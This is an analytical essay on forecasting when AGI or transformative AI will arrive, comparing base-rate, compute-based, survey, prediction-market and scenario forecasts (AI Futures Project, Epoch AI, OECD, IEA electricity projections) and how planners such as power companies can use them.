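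The AI Futures Project expects another year of data to make its forecasts more certain on average. But if the data suggest that AI will take longer, its forecasters may become less certain, because they have to spread the probability over more years in which computing power and labour grow slowly.

The argument depends on growth in inputs mattering more than their level. If computing power grows by a factor of 1.56 a year after 2030, researchers in 2035 will have about nine times as much as in 2030. If every experiment had the same chance of revealing a missing idea, AGI would be much more likely to arrive in 2035 than in 2030. The usual reply is that ideas get harder to find. That fits the gradual improvement of algorithms, but rare discoveries may not follow the same pattern.

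The possible requirements may also be close together. If AI is only slightly short of automating research in 2030, much of the remaining probability is on requirements just above that level, which even slow growth could reach within a few years. 80,000 Hours accepts this in its middle scenario, where an automated coder is still likely in the early 2030s. The research feedback loop could also keep the yearly chance high.

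A forecaster's yearly chance can fall even without any slowdown. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to be fairly easy, with a 20% chance of arriving each year, or hard, with a 2% chance. The average for 2027 is 11%. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, the forecaster should suspect that it is hard, and the chance for 2031 is 7.5%. If it still hasn't arrived by the end of 2035, the chance for 2036 is 4.5%, even though the 20% and 2% rates haven't changed.

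### The chance of a breakthrough

Better data efficiency or a good method of continual learning could raise the yearly chance again. 80,000 Hours observes that new drivers of AI progress, such as reasoning models, have recently appeared every one or two years, while fundamental advances such as deep learning or the Transformer have come about once a decade. If such advances arrive independently at a constant average rate, the chance of at least one within t years is:

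1 − e^(−rate × t)

At one per decade, the rate is 0.1 a year. From the end of 2026 to the end of 2030 is four years, so the chance is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.

| Average time between advances | At least one by the end of 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 55% | 83% | 94% |
| 10 years | 33% | 59% | 75% |
| 20 years | 18% | 36% | 50% |

The last row also applies if fundamental advances come once a decade but only half of them ease the limits that hold AI back. For example, a major advance in image generation might not help with continual learning.

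Discoveries also take time to put to use. Researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017, and GPT-4 came out six years later. If the delay is five years, a breakthrough must arrive by the end of 2030 to have its full effect by the end of 2035, so the relevant chance is 33%, not 59%. The delay may be shorter now that companies have huge data centres ready to test new methods.

A rate of one per decade is little more than a guess. If researchers had made two fundamental advances in 20 years, a standard 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from one every 83 years to one every three years. The chance of another by 2035 could be anywhere from 10% to 96%. People also decide only afterwards which advances were fundamental, and they may disagree about how many there were.

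The rate of discovery may not be constant. The number of machine-learning papers has roughly doubled every two years, and OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 by March 2025. This growth should bring discoveries faster unless they get harder at the same pace. Discoveries can also come in clusters, because one makes the next possible. The Transformer, for example, would have been of little use before researchers knew how to train deep networks on large numbers of chips.

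Breakthroughs could even make the yearly chance of AGI rise after 2030. Suppose the decade begins without one, AGI has a 2% chance each year until a breakthrough and 15% afterwards, and breakthroughs come once a decade on average. In 2031 the overall chance is about 3%, because a breakthrough probably hasn't happened yet. By 2040 it is about 8%, and the chance of AGI arriving at some point in those ten years is 47%, compared with 18% if there were no breakthroughs. A forecaster who expects the old methods to stall can still reasonably think AGI is fairly likely in the 2030s.

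### Forecasts from base rates and computing requirements

In 2021, Tom Davidson published a forecast for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy that deliberately ignored most of what people knew about AI. His "semi-informative priors" treated each year of AI research as an attempt that had failed so far. In the simplest version, the chance of success next year is:

1 ÷ (m + n)

n is the number of failed years since the field began in 1956, and m expresses how hard the goal looked at the start. With m at 300 and 64 failed years by 2020, the chance was 1 in 364, or less than 0.3%. Davidson also counted attempts by the growth of research effort and computing power, which raised the estimate. His central forecast was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. This was useful as a starting point for someone with no view on the technology, but it gave no weight to how close AI seemed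 to be.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. She based her range on comparisons with biology, including the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up and the total performed by evolution. She then projected when someone could afford that much computation. Her median was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

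Epoch AI built a similar model in 2023 but derived the training requirement from the Chinchilla law. The researchers estimated how much training a model would need before a human judge had to read a very long text to tell its work from an expert's. Their central range for the length of this text was 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with the length of a scientific paper as a guide. They then drew thousands of combinations of spending, chip efficiency and algorithmic progress, and counted how many met the requirement by each year.

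The median was 2029, but the 80% range ran from 2025 to 2084. The model gave transformative AI a 57% chance by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. This works out to a yearly chance of about 11% until 2030, 5% until 2050 and 1% after that. The yearly chance drops partly because the researchers capped algorithmic progress and the share of world output that could be spent on a training run. The range is also wide because they were uncertain about the requirement. If it is very high, growth reaches those caps before it meets the requirement.

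Epoch AI didn't present these numbers as its overall view and warned that such models can exaggerate the chance of very long timelines. Some of the most important inputs came from an internal poll. The model shows how a forecast can have an early median and still leave a lot of probability for the second half of the century.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project forecasts growth in effective compute and estimates how much an automated coder would require. It defines this milestone as the point when the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

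The project's forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later since they published the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, partly because of the switch to METR's new set of tasks.

The two had used the same model with different settings, and their medians were still two years apart. Readers can easily mistake a difference between two forecasters for a change in one forecaster's view. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, complained of substantial errors in press articles about their forecasts. To reduce confusion, the project now shows Kokotajlo's settings by default on its website.

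At first, the model used METR's time horizon to estimate the requirement. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) called the weaknesses of this method huge. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree about whether the horizon will grow faster than exponentially as effective compute rises, and this assumption can change the forecast enormously.

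In August they added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. They prefer the uplift method, in which they subtract one from the uplift, estimate how quickly the result doubles, and extend the trend until it reaches the level of an automated coder.

According to 80,000 Hours, the project thinks that AI has made coders at AI companies about twice as productive and that the trend leads to a 20-fold uplift in 2028. The number that doubles is the uplift minus one, so it has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings. To do that between August 2026 and mid-2028, it has to double every five months.

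Small differences in the starting figures can change a forecast a lot. Surveys of Anthropic's staff put coding uplift at 1.25 and, seven months later, at 4. At that rate, uplift minus one doubles every two months, and uplift would reach 19 after another five months. If the first figure had been 1.5, the doubling time would be nearly three months. People are unlikely to judge their own productivity accurately enough to tell 1.25 from 1.5.

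The project's latest forecast is much more sudden. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded to METR's finding that progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as before. METR guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration, which the forecasters translate into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

METR also said it wouldn't be surprised by an overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3. The same calculation gives 1.2 to 2.4 for AI's part.

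All of the project's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development a lot. A company would then prefer having only AI researchers to having a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, gave only an even chance of such an AI arriving before 2029. The new forecast implies a chance of more than 50% for 2027 alone.

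A single report on one company, with its most important evidence redacted, is a narrow basis for such a large change. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agrees that AI is speeding up research but finds it hard to say by how much. Cotra, who now works at METR, also called for much more and better evidence. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and admit their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt these would undermine the main conclusion.

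Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the change was in the right direction but that some people moved their forecasts too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Several forecasters changed their estimates at once, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because they were all reacting to the same report.

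### Todd's split and the case for decades

Benjamin Todd's forecast for 80,000 Hours, updated in October 2026, has three scenarios. He gives 40% to AI having transformative effects within a few years, 30% to slower progress that produces those effects before 2036, and 30% to everything else, including AI remaining a tool for decades. He assumes no major pause and says the numbers can easily move by 25 percentage points from day to day.

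If his fast scenario ends with 2029, these numbers work out to a yearly chance of about 16% from 2027 to 2029 and 11% from 2030 to 2035, with a median of 2031. The drop is surprisingly small, since Todd also writes that the yearly chance of AI able to contribute to AI research will fall substantially if it hasn't arrived by 2028 to 2032. Most of the fall in his forecast must come after 2035. But a rough split into three may be too imprecise to test his argument, because with his 25-point margin the yearly chance before 2030 could be anywhere from 5% to 30%.

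80,000 Hours considers Ege Erdil's Epoch AI article, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, probably the most influential argument against AGI in the near term, and mentions 30 years in connection with it. If the yearly chance of AGI were constant, a median 30 years away would mean a 2.3% chance each year and almost 9% within the first four years. Todd calls it overconfident to put less than 10% on AGI before 2030, so someone with Erdil's general outlook could nearly agree with Todd about that period but would disagree with him much more about the 2030s.

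Hastings-Woodhouse describes several reasons people expect a long wait. One is Moravec's paradox. The computer scientist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it was easier to make computers play checkers like an expert than to give them a one-year-old's perception and movement. Movement evolved over a far longer period than abstract reasoning, so the abilities AI still lacks may be the hardest ones. This is a serious argument about robots, but it is less convincing about office work, where AI has also improved at messier tasks, although from a lower level.

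Another argument is that discovery may be limited by something other than intelligence. Newton and Leibniz independently invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace independently described natural selection, which suggests that discoveries happen when the groundwork exists. Automated researchers might have to wait for the same groundwork. But the mathematical problems that OpenAI claims to have solved had been open for a long time, and the groundwork for many of them apparently already existed. The argument has more force in biology and engineering, which depend more on experiments.

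### Surveys and forecasting platforms

The research group AI Impacts has asked large numbers of published AI researchers for their forecasts. The median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people was about 2060 in its 2022 survey and 2047 in its 2023 survey.

The 2023 survey, which Grace and colleagues described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, had 2,778 participants. They gave this milestone a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047, assuming that science continued without serious disruption. These answers imply a yearly chance of about 2.6% until 2027 and 2.9% from then until 2047. They show no peak around 2030, but there could still be one between the two dates, because two points give little information about the years between them.

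The researchers also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation. The median was 2116, 69 years after the 2047 median for every task. This makes little sense if an occupation is made up of tasks. Some participants may have thought of jobs where customers want a human, but it is more likely that people answer such questions by impression. A forecaster should therefore be careful about treating 2047 as the field's considered view.

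The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters, who have performed unusually well in forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

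These dates are earlier than unconditional ones would be because they assume that AGI arrives this century. With an 80% chance of AGI this century, the overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. The experts' unconditional median must therefore be later than 2050.

On Metaculus, anyone can submit a forecast and change it at any time. In July 2026, the median forecast of about 1,900 people for the first general AI system was October 2032. That system has to pass a long conversation test, do well on academic and programming questions, and assemble a complicated model car. For "weakly general" AI, a less demanding test that doesn't require controlling a robot, the median was August 2028, about four years earlier.

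### How much definitions explain

The table puts the forecasts in order of their dates.

| Forecast | Date of forecast | What has to happen | Median | Spread or other dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2020 | AI as transformative as the industrial revolution | About 2050 | Moved to 2040 in 2022 |
| Davidson | 2021 | AGI | After 2100 | 8% by 2036, 20% by 2100 |
| Epoch AI model | 2023 | Same as Cotra | 2029 | 80% range: 2025 to 2084 |
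| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 | 10% by 2027 |
| Erdil | 2025 | Broad automation | Decades away | |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AI better than top professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | 2050, if before 2100 | 20% not before 2100 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | General AI, including robot control | October 2032 | Weaker version: August 2028 |
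| Todd for 80,000 Hours | October 2026 | AI with transformative effects | About 2031 | 30% after 2035 or never |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | Assumes no large deliberate slowdown |

Definitions explain much of the difference between the AI Futures Project and other forecasters. A superhuman AI researcher could exist before AI is good at medicine, management or manual work. Someone could expect one in 2027 and full automation of office work several years later without contradicting either the project or the other forecasters. In the project's earlier forecasts, AI that beats human experts at nearly all cognitive work came one to three years after the automated coder.

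Differences in wording explain less of the gap between Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute. The Metaculus question requires a robot, while the Institute's test leaves out physical work, yet the Metaculus date is 17 years earlier. The Institute does set a much higher standard for professional work, and most of its panel has to agree that AI has met it. But Todd's forecast is also for AI that can do most of the economically important thinking, and his median is nearly 20 years before the panel's, so wording alone seems unlikely to explain the difference.

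The dates of the answers matter too. AI Impacts' 2023 survey predates reasoning models, and the Institute's panel answered before METR's report on Anthropic. We don't know how the same people would answer in November 2026. Differences in who takes part are harder to correct for. Someone who expects AGI soon is more likely to work at an AI company or forecast on Metaculus, while a researcher with a narrow speciality may never have thought much about the question.

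The remaining disagreement is mostly about how quickly success on tests will lead to success at work. Forecasters who expect AI to learn ordinary jobs as quickly as it learned programming have little reason to put much probability on the years after 2040. AI solving another set of mathematics problems should do little to persuade those who think it will need slow, practical experience to learn these jobs.

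### The track record

Most of these groups have moved their forecasts earlier. AI Impacts' median moved 13 years earlier in one year. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that the Metaculus date had moved by more than two decades since 2022, and that people whose timelines have shortened are much easier to find than people whose timelines have lengthened.

Forecasters who can predict which way they will next revise a forecast should revise it now. Repeated changes in one direction therefore suggest that they used to react too slowly to evidence. But many of the changes followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and one large surprise doesn't prove a lasting bias. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later and then earlier again, so its next change could go either way.

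The Forecasting Research Institute found in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that its median expert appears to be substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. Todd's missed forecast for FrontierMath is consistent with this finding. The finding is a good reason to distrust the panel's near-term forecasts of test scores, but a weaker reason to move its median of 2050, because that forecast is about the quality of work in every office occupation.

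*How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which Epoch AI wrote with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, checked the forecasts from an AI Digest survey about 2025. In January 2026, Epoch AI described those forecasts as mostly right about benchmarks and mixed on real-world effects. The mixed record on real-world effects matters more for forecasts beyond 2030, because most definitions of AGI require AI to do useful work.

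The errors go in both directions. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster reports expecting the time horizon on easily checked programming tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tests. It now seems to be about 20 times as long, and could plausibly be more than 100 times as long. On tasks chosen at random inside AI companies, however, the horizon is a third to a half as long as on METR's tests.

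Naam argues that this last gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than in the AI 2027 scenario or an extension of METR's trend. Redwood Research doesn't think the gap is growing quickly, and four months of data from one company can't settle the disagreement. If the gap stays at a factor of two or three, it delays any given milestone by less than a year at the recent rate of progress.

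Good forecasts for next year show that a forecaster knows what AI can do, understands how benchmarks work and has a reasonable estimate of the current pace of progress. A forecaster who keeps getting those things wrong deserves less trust about 2035.

But a one-year test reveals little about skill at long-range forecasting. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, when the growth rate is estimated from five past yearly changes, misjudging it accounts for one sixth of the squared error at one year and two thirds at ten. A forecaster can therefore do well for several years with a growth rate that is badly wrong over a decade. Short-range tests also can't show whether investment will continue after 2030 or how often breakthroughs arrive. The superforecasters' reputation is similarly limited as evidence about long-range skill, because tournament questions usually resolve within a year or so.

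If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, that will be only weak evidence about which forecasters were right. If one forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving each year from 2027 through 2030 and another gives it 2%, their probabilities of four years without AGI are 66% and 92%. After those four years, an observer who trusted them equally at the start should still give the first forecaster a 42% chance of having been right.

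## Scenarios, cut-off dates and conditional forecasts in practice

Many forecasters put no probabilities on the 2030s. Some stop at a date beyond which they think they have too little evidence. Others describe several possible futures without saying how likely each is, give a range that widens over time, or forecast only what will happen if some condition holds.

### Stopping at 2030

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* and the International AI Safety Report both forecast only as far as 2030, about as far ahead as forecasters can rely on orders and construction plans. An end date also makes a forecast easier to grade.

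The Safety Report's readers are governments, which also face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. They may commit themselves to measures that don't work if they act before the risks are clear, or act too late if they wait for proof. A forecast that stops in 2030 doesn't solve this for decisions whose effects last longer. A chip factory that TSMC decides to build in 2028 will serve demand in the 2030s, so the company has to make assumptions about those years. If forecasters offer nothing for that period, planners will probably assume that growth continues or levels off, without examining either assumption.

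Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI went further in a 2025 podcast about the next 15 years, recorded after the release of Grok 4. They extended the organisation's trend lines and asked at each step what was most likely to happen next. In their story, the largest training run reaches 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. Expansion then slows because each larger round of construction takes longer. By about 2035, AI can do every cognitive task as cheaply as a person, and the economy grows by 10% a year. They didn't expect 30% growth at that point, because people in the United States spend only about 30% of their working time on tasks that someone could do entirely remotely. Faster growth would require robots, perhaps hundreds of millions of them by 2038. One of the two then said that "by 2040, we are at the point where my forecasting fails".

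A scenario made of the most likely steps can still be very unlikely as a whole. If it has five steps and each has a 60% chance of following from the one before, the whole scenario has about an 8% chance of happening. Sevilla and Edelman said that events would almost certainly not follow the exact path they described.

The most likely date can also be much earlier than the median. With a constant 10% chance of AGI each year, the most likely year is 2027, although the median is 2033. One speaker thought their own median might be a decade later than the date in the story, because they could think of more ways for progress to slow down than to speed up. The other speaker gave a 90% interval from 2027 to 2045 or 2050 for AI that can do all cognitive tasks.

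Parts of the story already look too cautious, though this is little evidence about robots in 2038. In its most likely version, AI does most of the work on one famous problem in mathematics or physics by the end of the decade. If OpenAI's claims about open mathematical problems are correct, this happened about four years early. The speakers also thought that AI companies might double their revenue every year until 2030, but Anthropic's annualised revenue grew fivefold in the first five months of 2026.

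### The OECD's four scenarios

In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, written for the OECD, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four scenarios for how AI could develop. They reviewed the research, interviewed nine experts, asked a larger expert group to comment on the scenarios, and extended existing trends. They used evidence up to October 2025. They gave the scenarios no probabilities because they considered the future too uncertain.

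The table shows what each scenario implies for the middle of 2030. The ratings come from the OECD's scale of AI abilities, on which 5 is roughly human level. In late 2024, the best systems were rated 2 on both abilities shown.

| Scenario | Software tasks AI completes half the time | Problem solving | Robotic intelligence | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | 4 hours | 2 | 2 | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
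| Progress slows | 2 days | 3 | 2 | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | 24 days | 4 | 3 | Moore's law for computer chips |
| Progress accelerates | More than a month | 5 | 4 | Cost of DNA sequencing |

Hobbs and colleagues count a month as 43,830 minutes, so a day here means 24 hours of work. The 24 days in the third scenario are 576 hours, or about three and a half months of full-time work.

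The task lengths in all four scenarios start from a time horizon of 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months. In the first scenario, the time horizon doubles once more and then stops growing. In the second, each doubling takes 30% longer than the last. In the third, the doubling time stays constant, and in the fourth, each doubling is 10% faster than the one before.

The forecast depends heavily on that 10%, which Hobbs and colleagues admit is fairly arbitrary. If the first doubling takes seven months and each one is 10% faster than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 70 months. They calculate that the fourth scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling were 30% faster than the last, in 2034 if it were 3% faster, and in 2037 with no acceleration. They also use another kind of cut-off, based on task length rather than a date. They don't extend task lengths beyond a month,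 because they think the measure stops being useful there.

The scenarios differ much more in some fields than in others. For navigating websites, the task length is 4 minutes if progress stalls and 14 days if it continues, a 5,000-fold difference. For driving without human intervention, the range is narrower, from 3 hours to one day, because that measure has doubled only about every 20 months.

A year of new data has made the two slower scenarios much less plausible for software. METR's November 2026 update put the time horizon of recent models at about 40 hours, which is ten times the figure for stalled progress and close to the 48 hours that the second scenario gives for mid-2030. The time horizon now has to double only every 11 months to reach 576 hours by then. If it doubles every seven months, it will pass even the one-month mark in spring 2029. Task lengths therefore no longer help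 much to distinguish the third scenario from the fourth, although the fourth also assumes that AI learns continually and matches people at almost every kind of thinking.

Hobbs and colleagues mention that AI could advance quickly until 2027 and then plateau. They also describe variants in which some abilities fall behind. In one, "Forgetful AI", systems become much better at creative work and at monitoring their own reasoning, but can't reliably learn anything that wasn't in their training data. This variant fits Epoch AI's board-game results from July 2026 better than any of the main scenarios, though models had improved at the game by October.

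Without probabilities, the scenarios are hard to use and almost impossible to prove wrong, since they cover everything from a plateau at the 2025 level to AI that surpasses people. A ministry that wants to prepare for all four still has to decide how much to spend on each. The interviews give some guidance, because the abilities the nine experts expected for 2030 mostly matched the second and third scenarios. But some of them also considered AI beyond human level plausible by 2030, and others doubted that AI would reach human level even within decades.

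Bengio was one of the nine, and the International AI Safety Report, which he chairs, drew on the OECD's scenarios. If both publications describe a similar range of futures, their agreement shouldn't count as two independent opinions.

Other organisations use scenarios similarly. The UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* described five futures, which officials could use to look for policies that would work in all of them. GO-Science, the government's science office, published an updated set, *AI Scenarios 2030*, and wants departments to test their plans against the same futures. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2025) combines different rates of AI progress with different levels of workforce skill. This is useful for employers because the same AI could affect jobs very differently depending on whether people know how to use it.

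### AI 2027 after its first year

The AI Futures Project took the opposite approach in AI 2027, writing one detailed story, with numbers, that it could later compare with events. In the story, AI takes over all coding at the leading company in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by the end of that year.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated that progress on AI 2027's quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule. It correctly predicted that computer-using agents would exist but few people would use them, and that some professionals would rely on coding agents. It also predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the AI Futures Project later estimated the gap at two months or less.

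The 65% can be turned into new dates. The story's final year begins 21 months after its publication in April 2025 and ends 33 months after it. At the slower pace, these become:

21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months

33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months

The events of 2027 would then happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The forecasters also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, which pushed the events back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

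The result depends on how they combine the predictions. They averaged within categories first, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated the total. When they counted every prediction equally, the median pace was 84%, and the final year would run from about May 2027 to July 2028 before any adjustment.

Individual results varied widely. The forecasters had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The time horizon at 80% success matched the forecasters' model but advanced at only two thirds of the pace shown in a graph they published, because they had drawn the graph incorrectly. AI's contribution to research speed was behind schedule, mainly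 because they had overestimated it at the start.

They also listed what they would watch in 2026. By autumn, the time horizon was far behind the timetable of AI 2027, while revenue and the speed-up in AI research were close to it. AI 2027 had the 80% time horizon reaching about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of the year, but in September it was about three hours. The scenario put the leading company's revenue at $55 billion a year in 2026, and Anthropic's had passed $47 billion by May. It also had AI making research on AI software 1.9 times as fast by the end of the year, close to the 1.7 that the group later derived from METR's report on Anthropic.

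A single story is easy to understand and check, but readers can mistake its details for equally confident predictions. The forecasters also graded themselves, and could grade only the first few months. Their fairly good results for 2025 don't show that the events of the final year will happen, because those depend on automated research, which had hardly begun.

### Widening ranges in electricity forecasts

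Energy agencies have to look further ahead, because power plants and lines last for decades. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world total. In its base case, that rises to 945 terawatt-hours in 2030 and about 1,200 in 2035. Hobbs and colleagues cite the agency's estimate that data centres will cause 20% of the growth in electricity demand until 2030 in advanced economies, where demand had barely grown for decades.

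The agency also gives a high case, with faster adoption of AI and fewer delays in construction, and a low case, with slower adoption and more bottlenecks. The cases range from roughly 670 to 1,260 terawatt-hours in 2030 and from 700 to 1,700 in 2035. The highest figure is 1.9 times the lowest in 2030 and 2.4 times in 2035.

A ratio of 2.4 is small compared with the uncertainty about AI, and the range leaves out some simple possibilities. In the base case, demand grows by almost 15% a year until 2030 and by about 5% a year afterwards. If it kept growing by 15%, it would reach nearly 1,900 terawatt-hours in 2035, more than in the high case. All of the agency's cases therefore assume that growth slows sharply around 2030. That may well happen, for the same reasons that growth in computing power is likely to slow, but a planner who treats 1,700 terawatt-hours as the upper limit is accepting this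 assumption, perhaps without noticing.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for American power companies, worked with Epoch AI on a forecast that uses trends in AI more directly. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) estimated that the largest single training run would need 1 to 2 gigawatts in 2028 and 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030, so the ratio of the high estimate to the low one doubles in two years. It also projected that the capacity of all AI data centres in the United States would grow from about 5 gigawatts to more than 50 by the end of the decade. Running constantly, 50 gigawatts of capacity would use about 440 terawatt-hours a year, nearly half of what the International Energy Agency's base case projects for all data centres worldwide in 2030. Real data centres don't run at full power constantly, but the comparison suggests that forecasts based on AI trends are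 higher than the agency's.

Revisions to such forecasts can be confusing because the old and new figures may not measure the same thing. In January 2024, the agency projected that data centres and cryptocurrencies together would use between 620 and 1,050 terawatt-hours in 2026, with a central figure of just over 800. Interpolating smoothly between the figures in its 2025 base case gives only about 550 for 2026. The later figure leaves out cryptocurrencies, so the agency lowered its forecast by less than the difference between the two figures.

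### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

The AI Futures Project's current dates hold only if nobody deliberately slows AI development a lot. In another of its scenarios, *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this scenario as a recommendation, not as a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can delay superintelligence until the world is better prepared, but can't prevent it.

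In 2026, a prominent forecasting group proposed a ten-year delay and OpenAI restricted work on Astra, which made it harder for forecasters to justify treating a deliberate slowdown as a remote possibility. But restrictions differ greatly in their effects. A pause of a few weeks at one company may delay AI by less time than the pause lasts, because researchers can move chips to other models, as OpenAI's quickly did with most of the chips freed by the restriction. An agreement between governments to limit training everywhere could change AI progress throughout the 2030s.

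A forecaster can include the possibility of a slowdown by giving it a probability. Take the earlier example in which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, and suppose this holds only without a slowdown. Add a 25% chance that governments slow development immediately and permanently, which reduces the yearly chance to 2%. The chance that AGI hasn't arrived after t years is then:

0.75 × 0.9^t + 0.25 × 0.98^t

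Accounting for a possible slowdown moves the median date for AGI only from 2033 to 2035, but it moves the date by which AGI has a 90% chance of having arrived from 2048 to 2074. A forecaster who reports only the median leaves out this larger change.

The real calculation is harder because the probability of a slowdown depends on how fast AI improves. Governments are more likely to intervene if AI improves quickly and people lose their jobs or become frightened. Sevilla and Edelman expected AI to become a dominant election issue by about 2030, and noted that the US Congress quickly approved trillions of dollars in aid when unemployment jumped during the Covid pandemic. A convincing forecast of very fast progress could help bring about policies that make it wrong. If so, adjusting the forecast with a separately chosen probability of a slowdown would exaggerate the probability of the fastest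 outcomes.

Economists have long made conditional forecasts. The US Congressional Budget Office projects the federal budget on the assumption that current laws stay the same, so its projections should not be read as predictions of the actual budget. In January 2001, it projected total surpluses of $5.6 trillion for 2002 to 2011. The government instead ran deficits of about $6.1 trillion, a difference of almost $12 trillion. Most of the difference came from new tax cuts and spending, which the office had deliberately excluded, and the rest came from a weaker economy and errors in the estimates.

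Congress still needs such projections because it can't tell what a new tax law will cost without an estimate of revenue under the old one. A forecast of AI without a slowdown can likewise help someone estimate how much a proposed restriction would change. Sevilla and Edelman defended leaving politics out of their own story on these grounds. Such a forecast is useful only if its condition is precise. "No major slowdown" could rule out a treaty, a national law, or a company delaying a release by six months, and forecasters who interpret it differently will give different dates even if they agree about the technology.

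### Using these forecasts to plan

Suppose a power company expects new data centres in its region but doesn't know how many. A gas plant takes less than two years to build. Epoch AI's forecast for 2030 covers that whole period, so the company can use it to decide how many plants it will need by then. A new transmission line takes about ten years, so the company has to plan for the years after 2030 before it knows what they will be like. It could apply for permits and buy land now, which costs far less than building, and decide on construction when it knows more.

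The company can use scenarios to test such a plan, checking whether it could repay its loans if demand stalls and connect customers quickly enough if demand accelerates. If the plan works in every scenario, it hardly matters that the scenarios have no probabilities attached. If it fails in one, the company has to judge how likely that scenario is or arrange some protection, for example by asking data-centre owners to guarantee their payments. An energy agency's range can show roughly how large the line should be, if the company also tests a case in which growth doesn't slow in 2030. A conditional forecast is most useful when the company assigns its own probability to the condition.

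The company can also choose signs to watch for, but they have to be clear enough to distinguish the possibilities. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, the time horizon would reach about 85 hours a year later if it doubled every 11 months, 130 hours if it doubled every seven, and 320 hours if it doubled every four. Although the fastest result is nearly four times the slowest, METR's confidence intervals are so wide that a single measurement in late 2027 might not show which doubling time was right. The AI Futures Project likewise expected that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to know whether the final year of its story was about to begin.

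A combination of signs is more informative than any single one. Sales of AI chips and capital spending by the largest technology companies would show whether growth in computing power is slowing. AI revenue would show whether companies can pay for the next expansion. Experiments on how much AI speeds up research would help show whether slower growth in computing power will matter, and tests of learning from experience would help show whether AI can spread beyond programming and mathematics. Binding limits on training are a much stronger sign of a deliberate slowdown than public statements are.

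The OECD's scenarios show how often such plans need revising. Their evidence ended in October 2025, and 13 months later one of the four task lengths for 2030 was far out of date and another nearly so. Lifland and colleagues intend to update their forecasts regularly, but the power company can't redesign a transmission line every time they change a date. It could review its plan once a year and decide in advance which changes would justify action. For example, it might start building if chip sales and signed contracts from data-centre owners have both grown faster than in its middle scenario for two years, and otherwise keep the permits and wait.
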